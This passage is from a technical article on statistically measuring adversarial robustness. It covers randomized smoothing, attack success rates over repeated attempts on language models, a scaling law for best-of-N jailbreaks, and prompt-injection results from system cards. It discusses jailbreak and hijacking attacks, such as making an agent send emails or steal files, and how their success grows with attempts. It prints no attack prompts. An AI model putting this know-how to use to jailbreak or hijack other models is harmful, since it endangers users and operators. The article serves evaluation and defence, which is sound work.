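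CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 pictures, far fewer than 989,534, so the experiments reached that number by adding random noise to copies of existing pictures. The resulting sample doesn't have quite the same distribution as new pictures. If the two distributions can differ by up to Λ in the probability of any event, the allowed share of exceptions grows from τ/p_min to (τ + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With the settings for PGD, a Λ of only 0.005 raises this limit from 1% to 102%, so there is no longer any guarantee.

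In practice the predictions held up better than that. On separate test pictures, 211 of 230 runs were consistent with the guarantee, and most violations were slight. This is encouraging evidence that the method works as an estimate, but a test on 10,000 further pictures cannot restore the guarantee that the noisy sampling weakened.

### Randomized smoothing

Random draws support a worst-case guarantee with high confidence in one important case, when an ordinary classifier f is replaced by a smoothed version of it. The smoothed version returns the class that f returns most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of the picture.

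Suppose f returns the right class with probability p over the noise around the original picture, and an attacker shifts the picture by some amount before the noise comes in. The shift changes p, but only gradually, because the two clouds of noisy pictures overlap. Among all classifiers with the same p, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For a flat boundary, p fixes the distance exactly, and the right class keeps its majority until the shift reaches that distance. The smoothed classifier is therefore robust to every ℓ2 change smaller than

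$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

provided that p is above one half. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The tester doesn't know p but can bound it from below by sampling. If all n draws give the right class, the bound at an error level of 0.001 is 0.001^(1/n), by the same reasoning as for draws without a failure. This sets a ceiling on the radius that n draws can support:

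| Draws | Lower bound on p if all agree | Largest radius | Largest radius for σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.5σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.2σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.8σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 4.3σ | 1.09 |

With σ = 0.25, a test of 100 draws can never certify the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, however robust the smoothed classifier is. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 draws raises the largest perturbation the test can certify by only about half. Increasing σ raises it in proportion, but also makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers both p and the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy.

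Smoothing uses its draws differently, to estimate how far away the flat boundary is. If the boundary is 0.25 away and σ is also 0.25, the noisy picture stays on the right side 84% of the time, and the tester can calculate the distance from this share. Typically, 1,000 draws certify a radius of about 0.21 and 100,000 certify about 0.246. Uniform draws with a limit of 0.5 would have found no failures. Smoothing noise is much longer, with a typical length of 0.25 × √3072, or about 14, so it crosses the boundary 16% of the time.

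The guarantee doesn't transfer to f, which may have adversarial examples well inside the certified radius. It also assumes an exact majority vote over all possible noise, while a deployed system uses a limited number of draws. If there are two classes and each draw has a 60% chance of giving the right one, a vote of 100 draws is wrong or tied about 3% of the time.

Smoothing also changes which property of f a developer should want. Baluta and colleagues describe two classifiers, one whose nearest failure is far from the input but has many more beyond it, and another whose nearest failure is closer but which has few failures in total. The second makes the better smoothed classifier because smoothing averages f's output over random noise, so the number of failures matters more than the distance to the nearest one.

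The normal noise used here gives an ℓ2 guarantee, which becomes weak when converted to ℓ∞. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74. With 100,000 draws, certifying that radius requires a σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the brightness range.

The error level applies to each picture separately. At 0.001, a tester who certifies 1,000 pictures should expect up to one wrong certificate. For all 1,000 certificates to be correct with 99.9% confidence, the error level per picture has to fall to one in a million, which lowers the ceiling at 100,000 draws from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ.

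## Counting repeated attempts on language models

Because a language model's replies vary, a test's result depends on k, the number of attempts on each case. A case is one forbidden request or one task with a hidden instruction. The attack success rate at k (ASR at k) is the share of cases in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Testers also report the share of all attempts that succeed, which can differ greatly from ASR at k, the share of cases with at least one success in k attempts. Suppose a tester makes 200 attempts on each of 40 cases, and 40 of the 8,000 attempts (0.5%) succeed. ASR at 200 is 100% if each case had one success, but 2.5% if all the successes came from a single case.

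### From single attempts to ASR at k

Write p_i for the chance that one attempt on case i succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so over m cases

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[1-(1-p_i)^k\Big].$$

If every case has a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, ASR at 200 is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. If half the cases have a rate of 1% and the other half cannot be broken, the average is still 0.5%, but ASR at 200 is only 43%, because 87% of the breakable half are broken within 200 attempts. In the extreme case, one case in 200 breaks on every attempt and the rest never do, and ASR stays at 0.5% however many attempts the attacker makes.

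For a given average success rate per attempt, ASR at k is highest when all cases have the same rate, because further attempts add little on a case that earlier attempts have probably already broken. The average therefore gives only an upper limit on ASR at k.

CAISI's results show that the chance of success per attempt can vary widely between real cases. Its staff also tried to make the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent described earlier carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every case had a 57% chance per attempt, all 25 attempts would fail in fewer than one case in a billion, so some cases must have had far lower chances.

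CAISI also recommends reporting each task separately, because the tasks differ in their consequences. Stealing files had a low success rate but would do far more damage than sending the harmless email, and an average success rate gives the two equal weight.

The more useful figure depends on the attacker. ASR at k measures the success of someone who keeps trying against the same target. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report on two versions of one model, describes an attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. For that attacker, the share of successful attempts is more useful. If that share is 0.5%, about five of the thousand agents that read the email would obey it.

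A tester who has made n attempts per case can calculate ASR at any smaller k without discarding the rest. If c of the n attempts on a case succeeded, the chance that k of them chosen at random include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of 200 attempts succeeds, the unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one success in k = 100 attempts is 50%. Treating 1/200 as the true success rate would give 39%, and this shortcut underestimates the chance on average.

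Testers also need to say what counts as one attempt. Suppose an attack program rewords its request after each refusal and succeeds on the tenth message. That is a success at k = 1 if the whole conversation counts as one attempt, but only at k = 10 if each message does.

### A scaling law for many attempts

A thousand attempts on each of several hundred cases take a lot of computation, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a formula for this. They assume that the success rates p of the cases follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is proportional to

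$$p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1},$$

and its mean is α/(α + β). The parameter α controls how many cases have rates close to zero. When it is below 1, the density is highest there, and smaller values of α mean more cases that are very hard to break.

One way to derive the law is to follow the cases that have not broken yet. The first attempt succeeds with an average probability of α/(α + β). By Bayes' rule, the cases that survive j attempts again have a Beta distribution, with β + j in place of β. The next attempt on them succeeds with an average probability of only α/(α + β + j), because the easier cases have already gone. Multiplying the chances of failure gives the share of cases still unbroken after k attempts:

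$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(k)=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large k.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. The average rate per attempt is then 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, and the constant in front of k^(−α) is 1.69. The table compares this mixture with a set of cases that all have a rate of 9.1%.

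| Attempts k | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR at k, all cases at 9.1% | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| ASR at k, Beta mixture | 9% | 41% | 74% | 89% | 96% |
| Success rate of the next attempt on unbroken cases (mixture) | 7.4% | 2.8% | 0.38% | 0.04% | 0.004% |

In the mixture, every tenfold increase in attempts breaks about 60% of the cases still unbroken, since 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4. ASR therefore keeps rising long after it seems to have levelled off. The exact product is a better choice than the approximation for small k. At 10 attempts, the approximation gives an ASR of 33%, while the product gives 41%.

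### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To apply the law, the tester counts the successes in n attempts on each case and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The best-performing version of the method then starts from the measured ASR at n and uses only α to extend it:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx 1-\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac nk\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, if the ASR after 100 attempts is 70% and α is 0.4, the predicted ASR after 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.30 × 0.40, or 88%.

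Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They used three attack programs, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges, which makes twelve combinations. For each request in each combination they ran 10,000 attempts to establish the true ASR at 1,000, then drew 100 of the attempts at random and predicted from those alone. The simple method in the comparison takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate. Four of the twelve results, in percentages, were:

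| Attack program | Target | Judge | True ASR at 1,000 | Predicted by the law | Predicted by the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2 | 74.3 | 63.4 |
| Augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6 | 82.5 | 67.0 |
| Augmentation | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0 | 88.9 | 65.4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 98.7 | 96.4 | 86.5 |

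Over all twelve combinations, the law was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the simple method by 12.04. The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the law, but its abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the twelve errors in its results table. The simple method does badly because it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as unbreakable, while the law assumes that some of these requests have low but positive success rates.

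The remaining errors mostly made the model look somewhat safer than it was. In nine of the twelve combinations, the law predicted a lower ASR than the true one, by up to six points.

The method works with fewer than 100 attempts per request. In one combination, it predicted an ASR at 50 of 93.05% from ten attempts per request, against a true value of 93.3%. How the attempts were divided among requests also mattered little. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average error was 2.27 points for 200 attempts on each of 40 requests and 2.15 points for 50 attempts on each of 159.

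Solving the formula for the number of attempts gives an estimate of how many are needed to reach a chosen ASR. Using 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that one attack would reach 95% after 466 attempts, and it took 484. In two other combinations, they predicted 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

Such predictions become unreliable when they extrapolate far beyond the attempts already made. Suppose ASR at 100 is 74% and the tester knows only that α lies between 0.3 and 0.5. ASR at 1,000 then lies between 87% and 92%, a fairly narrow range, but the number of attempts needed to reach 95% could be anywhere from about 2,700 to 24,000.

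### Rankings that change with k

Because α sets how fast the share of unbroken requests shrinks, the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, ADV-LLM did better than Augmentation on a single attempt, with success rates of about 27% and 15% estimated from the fitted distributions. Augmentation had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 attempts it had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

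The fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for Augmentation. A tenfold increase in attempts therefore removes about 31% of the unbroken requests under ADV-LLM and 57% under Augmentation. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

The ranking of two models under one attack can also change with the number of attempts, k. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success on every case against model A, while against model B it has a 20% chance on a tenth of the cases and no chance on the rest. At one attempt, A looks safer, with an ASR of 1% to B's 2%. At 10 attempts, B looks slightly safer, with 8.9% to A's 9.6%, and at 100 attempts the ASR is 63% for A and 10% for B. Comparing models at one k has the same weakness as comparing image classifiers at one ε, and the remedy in both cases is to report the whole curve.

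### Where the law can fail

The Beta distribution is only an assumption about how the rates vary. Feng and colleagues tested it statistically, and it passed in nine of the twelve combinations, was borderline in one and failed in two. The combinations it fit poorly had unusually many requests with rates near 0 or 1. Their predictions were still within about six points, so a moderately wrong shape seems tolerable for a tenfold extrapolation.

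Unbreakable cases are a bigger problem. Under a Beta distribution every case has a rate above zero, so ASR always approaches 100% in the end. A filter that blocks certain requests every time would stop it lower. Feng and colleagues give an extension in which a share u of the cases can never break:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k)\approx(1-u)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}\right).$$

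In the earlier example, half the cases have a rate of 1% and half have zero. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has an α of about 0.99 and a β of about 197. It predicts an ASR of 50% at 200 attempts and 83% at 1,000. The true values are 43% and 50%, and more attempts can't raise the ASR above 50% because half the cases have a rate of zero.

A small test can't reliably distinguish a case where attempts never succeed from one where they rarely do. If 100 attempts on a case all fail, its success rate could be zero or as high as 3%, and at 3%, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The law's predictions for these cases depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution, not on the tester's observations. A prediction for 100,000 attempts based on 100 would depend on that assumption even more.

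The law also treats the attempts on a case as independent. This held in the experiments because every attempt started afresh with a new attack text. Suppose that one attack text in ten works every time and the others never do. A hundred attempts with fresh texts would almost certainly include a success, while a hundred attempts with a single randomly chosen text would have only a 10% chance of including one. Testers should therefore state whether they drew new attack texts or only new replies to the same text.

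Treating attempts as independent can underestimate or overestimate a real attacker's chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better on later attempts, but repeated attempts also raise the chance of detection, as Anthropic points out. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, and each failure has a 2% chance of leading to a permanent ban. The attacker then has a 20% chance of succeeding before being banned, compared with 63% over 200 attempts with no risk of a ban. Bans protect a service less if the attacker can easily open another account.

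α and β describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of cases. Feng and colleagues say that changing the cases may change the fit and every prediction from it. Changing the attack matters at least as much, and a curve fitted to one attack does not bound what a better attack could achieve.

### Attack rates in system cards

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports ASR at several values of k for indirect prompt injection. One test, run by the security company Gray Swan, used 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios. These are the results for three of Anthropic's models:

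| Model | ASR at 1 | ASR at 10 | ASR at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't fully even, because Anthropic's models ran with its standard blocking filters, and Anthropic does not know which safeguards the other models had.

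The rates for Fable 5.1 rise almost in proportion to k, as expected when every rate is tiny. They are based on only five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate per attempt could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.16%.

Gray Swan also trained an attack program, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios and then made 200 attempts on each. It later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the results with extended reasoning switched on. The last two columns show the results when a filter also inspects incoming material for hidden instructions.

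| Model | Older attacker: attempts | Scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Scenarios | Stronger attacker with filter: attempts | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

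Opus 5 does better than Fable 5.1 under the older attacker but much worse under the stronger one, so someone who chose between them on the first result would have to reverse the decision. The gap between fixed and trained attacks is also very large. In the competition-based test, Fable 5.1 had an ASR at 15 of 0.3% on coding scenarios, while more than half of the stronger attacker's single attempts succeeded.

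The older attacker's results also show why we need success rates both per attempt and per scenario. Only 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, yet it broke two thirds of the scenarios at least once. Under the stronger attacker, the scenario counts are close to their maximum, so they hide most of the difference between the models. A smaller k, such as 1 or 10, would separate them better.

Which model looks most robust can depend on whether a tester counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. With the filter on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest share of successful attempts, but Sonnet 5 had one fewer broken scenario. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, in two of the 14 scenarios. Five attempts succeeded on Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore did better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios, but neither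 difference means much with so few successes.

According to Anthropic, some of the coding responses recorded for newer models came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, the system can pass it to Opus 4.8, which answers instead. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses recorded for Fable 5.1, 57% of those for Opus 5 and none of those for Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap between the Fable models and the other two to these substitutions.

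The stronger attacker's results for Fable 5.1 have the same explanation. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, including all those where the attack succeeded, which implies that nearly nine in ten attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded. None of the attacks succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That zero doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would resist the other attacks. The filter chose which requests to pass on, so those that stayed may have been less dangerous. The combined figure of 56.87% is the relevant one for a customer, who gets the whole system (here without the injection filter). But the test doesn't show researchers how robust the new model is to about two thirds of the requests.

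The 200 attempts also exclude the attacker Shade's previous training on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic regards the test as deliberately favorable to the attacker, because real attackers rarely know the exact setting in advance.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 17.8% success rate for a single attack attempt on an agent that operates a graphical interface. After 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so if the test had 14 scenarios, as the later test did, each scenario accounts for about seven percentage points.

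Models newer than Fable 5.1 are available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### When the judge is wrong

All of these rates also depend on the judge, whose mistakes add up in the same way as real successes. Suppose a model never gives forbidden help, but the judge wrongly reports a success on a share f of its replies. If the errors are independent and equally likely in every case, the false ASR at k is 1 − (1 − f)^k:

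| False-alarm rate per attempt | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, a safe model will appear to fail in 63% of cases when each case is attempted 1,000 times. Keeping this false attack success rate to about 1% requires a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless replies without any false alarms.

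False alarms inflate the measured success rate less if they are concentrated in a few cases. A judge that gives false alarms on 2% of replies in one case out of twenty, and on none in the others, also has an average false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At 1,000 attempts, it would produce a false success in only 5% of cases.

False alarms also distort results for models that do fail. In the Beta mixture with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the true ASR at 1,000 attempts is 89%, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per attempt would raise the measured ASR to 96%. A curve fitted to these measurements would be wrong, because false alarms make even unbreakable cases look breakable.

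Successes that the judge misses at random matter less as the number of attempts, k, grows. If a case has a success rate of 1% per attempt and the judge randomly misses a fifth of the successes, the measured chance of breaking the case within 200 attempts is 80% instead of 87%. At 1,000 attempts, the true and measured chances are both above 99.9%. A judge that always misses one particular kind of harmful reply is worse, because more attempts won't correct the error.

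In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the choice of judge changed the ASR at 1,000 by up to 9.56 percentage points. With the same attack program and Llama-3.1-8B as the target, it was 97.55% when judged by the HarmBench classifier and 87.99% when judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The classifier gave the higher figure in all six pairings of attack and target. An extra false-alarm rate of only 0.16% per attempt could explain the largest gap, but GPT-4.1-mini may instead have missed real successes. The prediction method can't show which explanation is right, because it predicts a given judge's results, including its errors.

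The usual remedy is to check reported successes a second time. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts, in which every apparent success received a second, independent judgement. The extra work is manageable when successes are rare. In a test with 159 requests and 1,000 attempts on each, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 159 false successes, few enough for people to read.

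If another model checks the first judge's results, the two may make the same mistakes. A second judge that wrongly accepts 1% of the first judge's false alarms reduces the combined false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001%, and the false ASR at 1,000 from 63% to 1%. If it accepts half of them, the false ASR is still 39%. Checking only the reported successes misses any that the first judge marked as failures, so a tester should also have people read a random sample of the apparent failures.

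Hijacking tests can often avoid the problem by using a program as the judge, since a program can check whether an agent forwarded an email or deleted a file. Anthropic uses such a checker for agents that work in a web browser. Requests for forbidden information are harder to judge, because someone has to decide whether the reply contains enough real help to count.

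## Is there a principled way to set the parameters?

A tester can calculate some parameters from a stated goal. For example, a margin of error of three percentage points at 95% confidence requires at most about 1,070 pictures, whatever the model. No similar formula gives the search budget, because the right amount of search depends on how hard the model's failures are to find, which the tester doesn't know.

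Write R for the true robust accuracy on a fixed set of pictures and R̂(B) for the estimate after B queries. If the tester keeps every failure found so far, then for B₁ < B₂

$$\hat R(B_1)\;\ge\;\hat R(B_2)\;\ge\;R.$$

More search can only lower the estimate towards R, but the inequality doesn't give the remaining distance. If the estimate stops falling, it may have reached R, or the attack may be stuck.

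The attack's own record can't show whether the model is robust or fragile, because a robust model and a fragile one can have the same scores and gradients at every point the attack visits. With the same random numbers, the attack then takes the same steps on both, so any rule based on that record that stops it on the robust model also stops it on the fragile one. A safe rule would need information that the attack doesn't collect, such as the bounds that a verifier computes from the weights.

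Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, extended the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks to adversarial attacks, and noted that proving that no adversarial example exists is therefore coNP-complete. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, some robust cases have no proof that can be checked as quickly as an adversarial example, so a log of failed attempts to find one can't serve as such a proof in general.

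There is a sound rule for when to stop searching and reject a model. If the requirement is a robust accuracy of 60% on the test pictures and the estimate falls to 59%, the tester can stop, because further search can't raise the estimate. There is no such stopping point for accepting a model, which is a difficulty for all the usual proposals for choosing a search budget.

### Fixed standard settings

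AutoAttack is the main example of a fixed search. It prevents a tester from making a model look good by choosing a weak attack, and it makes results comparable.

A standard that fixes only the norm and ε does not limit computation. Mądry's group published a challenge to attack a digit classifier at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, with no limit on queries. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports that Square Attack's developers used 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries per image. AutoAttack gives the same attack 200 times fewer, so two results from such a challenge may differ only because one attack used more computation.

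A fixed attack is also easy to game, even by accident. Suppose a developer trains ten models that all have a true robust accuracy of 40%, and AutoAttack overestimates it by 0 to 10 points. The model with the best score is then the one on which AutoAttack works worst. A developer who selects models with one attack should therefore test the final choice with others.

### Searching until the result stops moving

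Many testers increase the number of steps or restarts until the estimate levels off. This shows when a search is plainly too short, but an estimate that has levelled off can still be far from the true value.

Maho and colleagues measured half-distortion, the size of change that halves a model's accuracy, by running four label-only attacks on EfficientNet, a photograph classifier. Two levelled off within 3,000 queries, while the other two were still improving after 5,000. SurFree, the best of the four, was one that levelled off, and it gave a half-distortion of 3.56 brightness levels. A white-box attack on the same model gave 0.17. A tester who saw only SurFree's flat curve would have overestimated the half-distortion about twentyfold.

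The effect of extra iterations also depends on the attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests attacks on classifiers of spreadsheet-like data. Extra iterations of a gradient attack made little difference to the older models, but extra iterations of a gradient-free search did matter, mainly on one dataset and for models built from decision trees. The newer models seemed more sensitive to the number of gradient iterations, so a number that is high enough for one family of models may be too low for another.

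*RobustBlack* (2024) quadrupled the search budget of its two best black-box attacks on a defended classifier. One of them succeeded only 2.56% of the time, compared with 81.08% on the undefended version with the ordinary budget. The paper concludes that a limited budget had not caused the earlier low success rates. That conclusion is reasonable for those two attacks, but the experiment doesn't show how well a different attack would do.

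The curve can even look flat because the search has barely begun. Suppose 30% of the pictures have a failure that each restart has a 1 in 500 chance of finding. Ten restarts lower the estimate by 0.6 points, and ten more lower it by another 0.6. A tester who stops once a doubling lowers the estimate by less than one point would stop at 20 restarts, with an estimate almost 29 points too high. The next doubling, to 40 restarts, would have lowered it by 1.1 points.

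A tester can game the rule by adding effort in small amounts, since five more steps after the first 100 rarely change the result. Doubling the effort is a fairer test, and adding a different kind of attack is better still.

### Matching a real attacker

The tester could instead allow as much search as a real attacker could carry out. If a service blocks an account after 10,000 queries, a test with 10,000 queries per input allows as many as an attacker could make from one account. The tester still has to decide how many accounts the attacker can open, how skilled the attacker is and how long the result should stay valid.

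The query limit is difficult to set because attacks improve. Maho and colleagues report that the number of queries label-only attacks needed per photograph fell from around a million to tens of thousands, then to several thousand, and by 2021 to under 1,000. A tester who allowed 10,000 queries when the first of these attacks appeared would have found almost nothing, but a few years later that limit was ten times what the best attacks needed.

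A result of this kind therefore covers only one attack with 10,000 queries, not every attacker with that many. Głuch and Urbanke's theorems cover every attacker, but only for artificial tasks. A developer can also exploit the rule by assuming a weak opponent. An attacker who trains a substitute model offline may need only one query to the real model, so a limit on queries doesn't limit that attacker's computation. Testing with white-box access partly allows for future improvements in black-box attacks.

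### Tuning the attack automatically

An algorithm can choose the attack's settings for each model or even each picture. The tester tries many settings on each picture and keeps the smallest change that fools the model, which Maho and colleagues call "best effort mode". Trying eight step sizes with five restarts each takes 40 runs per picture.

They also found a shortcut for one attack, which calculates the step size from the loss and gradient at the original picture. They chose the step size so that, if the loss were a straight line, the attack would reach the decision boundary in a third of its allowed steps. The attack then uses the remaining steps to shrink the change. Pictures farther from the boundary get larger steps, without a separate search for the step size.

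Testers can safely choose an attack's settings after seeing the results, although doing this would spoil most other experiments. An adversarial example is real however the tester found it, so keeping the worst result for each picture still gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. It is harmful to choose in a way that makes the model look more robust, for example by dropping an attack because it succeeded too often.

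Even with automatic tuning, the tester must decide which attacks and settings to include. Scionis and colleagues tuned their division of queries on 17 defended models, and its average score on 13 others differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. The tuning therefore seems to carry over to similar models, but it may not work for defences that mask gradients, since the pool contained only gradient-based attacks. A developer could exploit this with a defence that stops every attack in the pool.

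When a setting can shift the result in either direction, the tester should decide beforehand how to choose it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does this for its limit on how concentrated an attack's changes may be. It chooses the limit based only on how much of the original attack's success rate remains, then runs its control experiments. The limit never changes in response to the controls, so it can't be chosen to make their results more favourable.

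### Fixing error and confidence in advance

Statistical rules come closest to a principled way to set the parameters. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate and a confidence level, and a formula such as the 3/n bound gives the number of random draws needed.

This settles the sampling error for the chosen distribution, but not whether that distribution is the right one or what failure rate is acceptable. It also doesn't address adversarial examples that random draws almost never hit. A tester can rig the test by choosing mild noise, setting the threshold after seeing the results, or repeating the test until the model passes. If a model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries.

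A formula can also depend on a judgement that is presented as an assumption. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, study natural changes such as blur and zoom, and define robustness as the share of alteration levels at which accuracy stays above a threshold. In one of their examples, testing ten evenly spaced levels gave a robustness of 100%, but the true value was much lower because accuracy fell below the threshold between the tested levels.

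The ASAP method chooses which levels to test as it goes. It assumes that the accuracy curve between two tested levels lies between two parabolas of a set curvature. If either parabola could cross the threshold, ASAP tests the midpoint and repeats the process on both halves. The maximum error is the total width of the intervals left unresolved, divided by the whole range. For image compression on handwritten digits, ASAP tested 17 levels in 39 minutes and gave 4.49%, while a test of 1,024 levels took about 39 hours and gave 4.59%.

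The error bound holds only if the assumed curvature is large enough for the real curve. Instead of choosing the number of levels, the tester now has to choose this curvature without seeing the curve. Robustness curves under attack don't need this assumption because they can only fall as ε grows. If the true robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 4 brightness levels and 50% at ε = 8, it must lie between 50% and 60% for every ε from 4 to 8.

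### How close attacks come to the true distance

On very small networks, an exact solver can find the smallest harmful change, so researchers can measure the search error directly. Marro and Lombardi did this for about 2,250 pictures each from the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For each picture, they compared the solver's result with the smallest ℓ∞ change found by any of six attacks or uniform noise. They used three network designs per dataset, each trained in three ways, with between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters.

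| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the true distance, strong settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Average excess, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Pictures with an error below 1/255, strong settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
| Pictures left out because the solver found no exact answer | 12.0% | 16.3% |

These errors are small. The faster settings did nearly as well as the strong ones and took about eight hours on one desktop computer. The main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours. The mix of attacks mattered more than their number. Three well-chosen attacks did almost as well as all seven methods on digits, and dropping the noise and the single-step attack made almost no difference.

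The attack distances also predicted the true ones almost perfectly, so Marro and Lombardi suggest correcting for the average excess. A tester could do this for similar networks, but a corrected distance is no longer a guaranteed upper bound.

A small error in distance can cause a much larger error in robust accuracy. If every distance is 4% too large, a test at 8 brightness levels wrongly counts pictures with true distances between 7.7 and 8 levels as robust. This adds about one point to the estimate where the robustness curve falls by three points per level, and nearly eight points where it falls by 25 points per level.

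There are reasons to doubt that large models would give such good results. The largest network had 80,000 parameters, while VGG16 has 138 million. None of the networks had a defence that masks gradients, and such defences have caused the worst known errors. The pictures that the solver couldn't finish may also be the ones on which attacks do worst. Marro and Lombardi say that the results may not hold for other data or defended models.

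Later comparisons with verifiers are less favourable to attacks. *E-Globe* (2026), which introduces a verifier, measured how low the right class's lead can fall within a fixed ε. On 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, PGD took about 0.002 seconds to find an adversarial example, but its estimate of the lowest lead was often off by more than 0.2. The new verifier's error stayed below 0.005. This is consistent with the earlier result, because an attack can find a failure without finding the worst one, and any failure shows that a picture isn't robust.

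The errors can change a decision, though. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) used a verifier to remove control networks that would do badly in unfamiliar conditions. In several cases, when gradient attacks replaced the verifier, the procedure kept unsuccessful networks that the verifier had removed.

### Dividing four million queries

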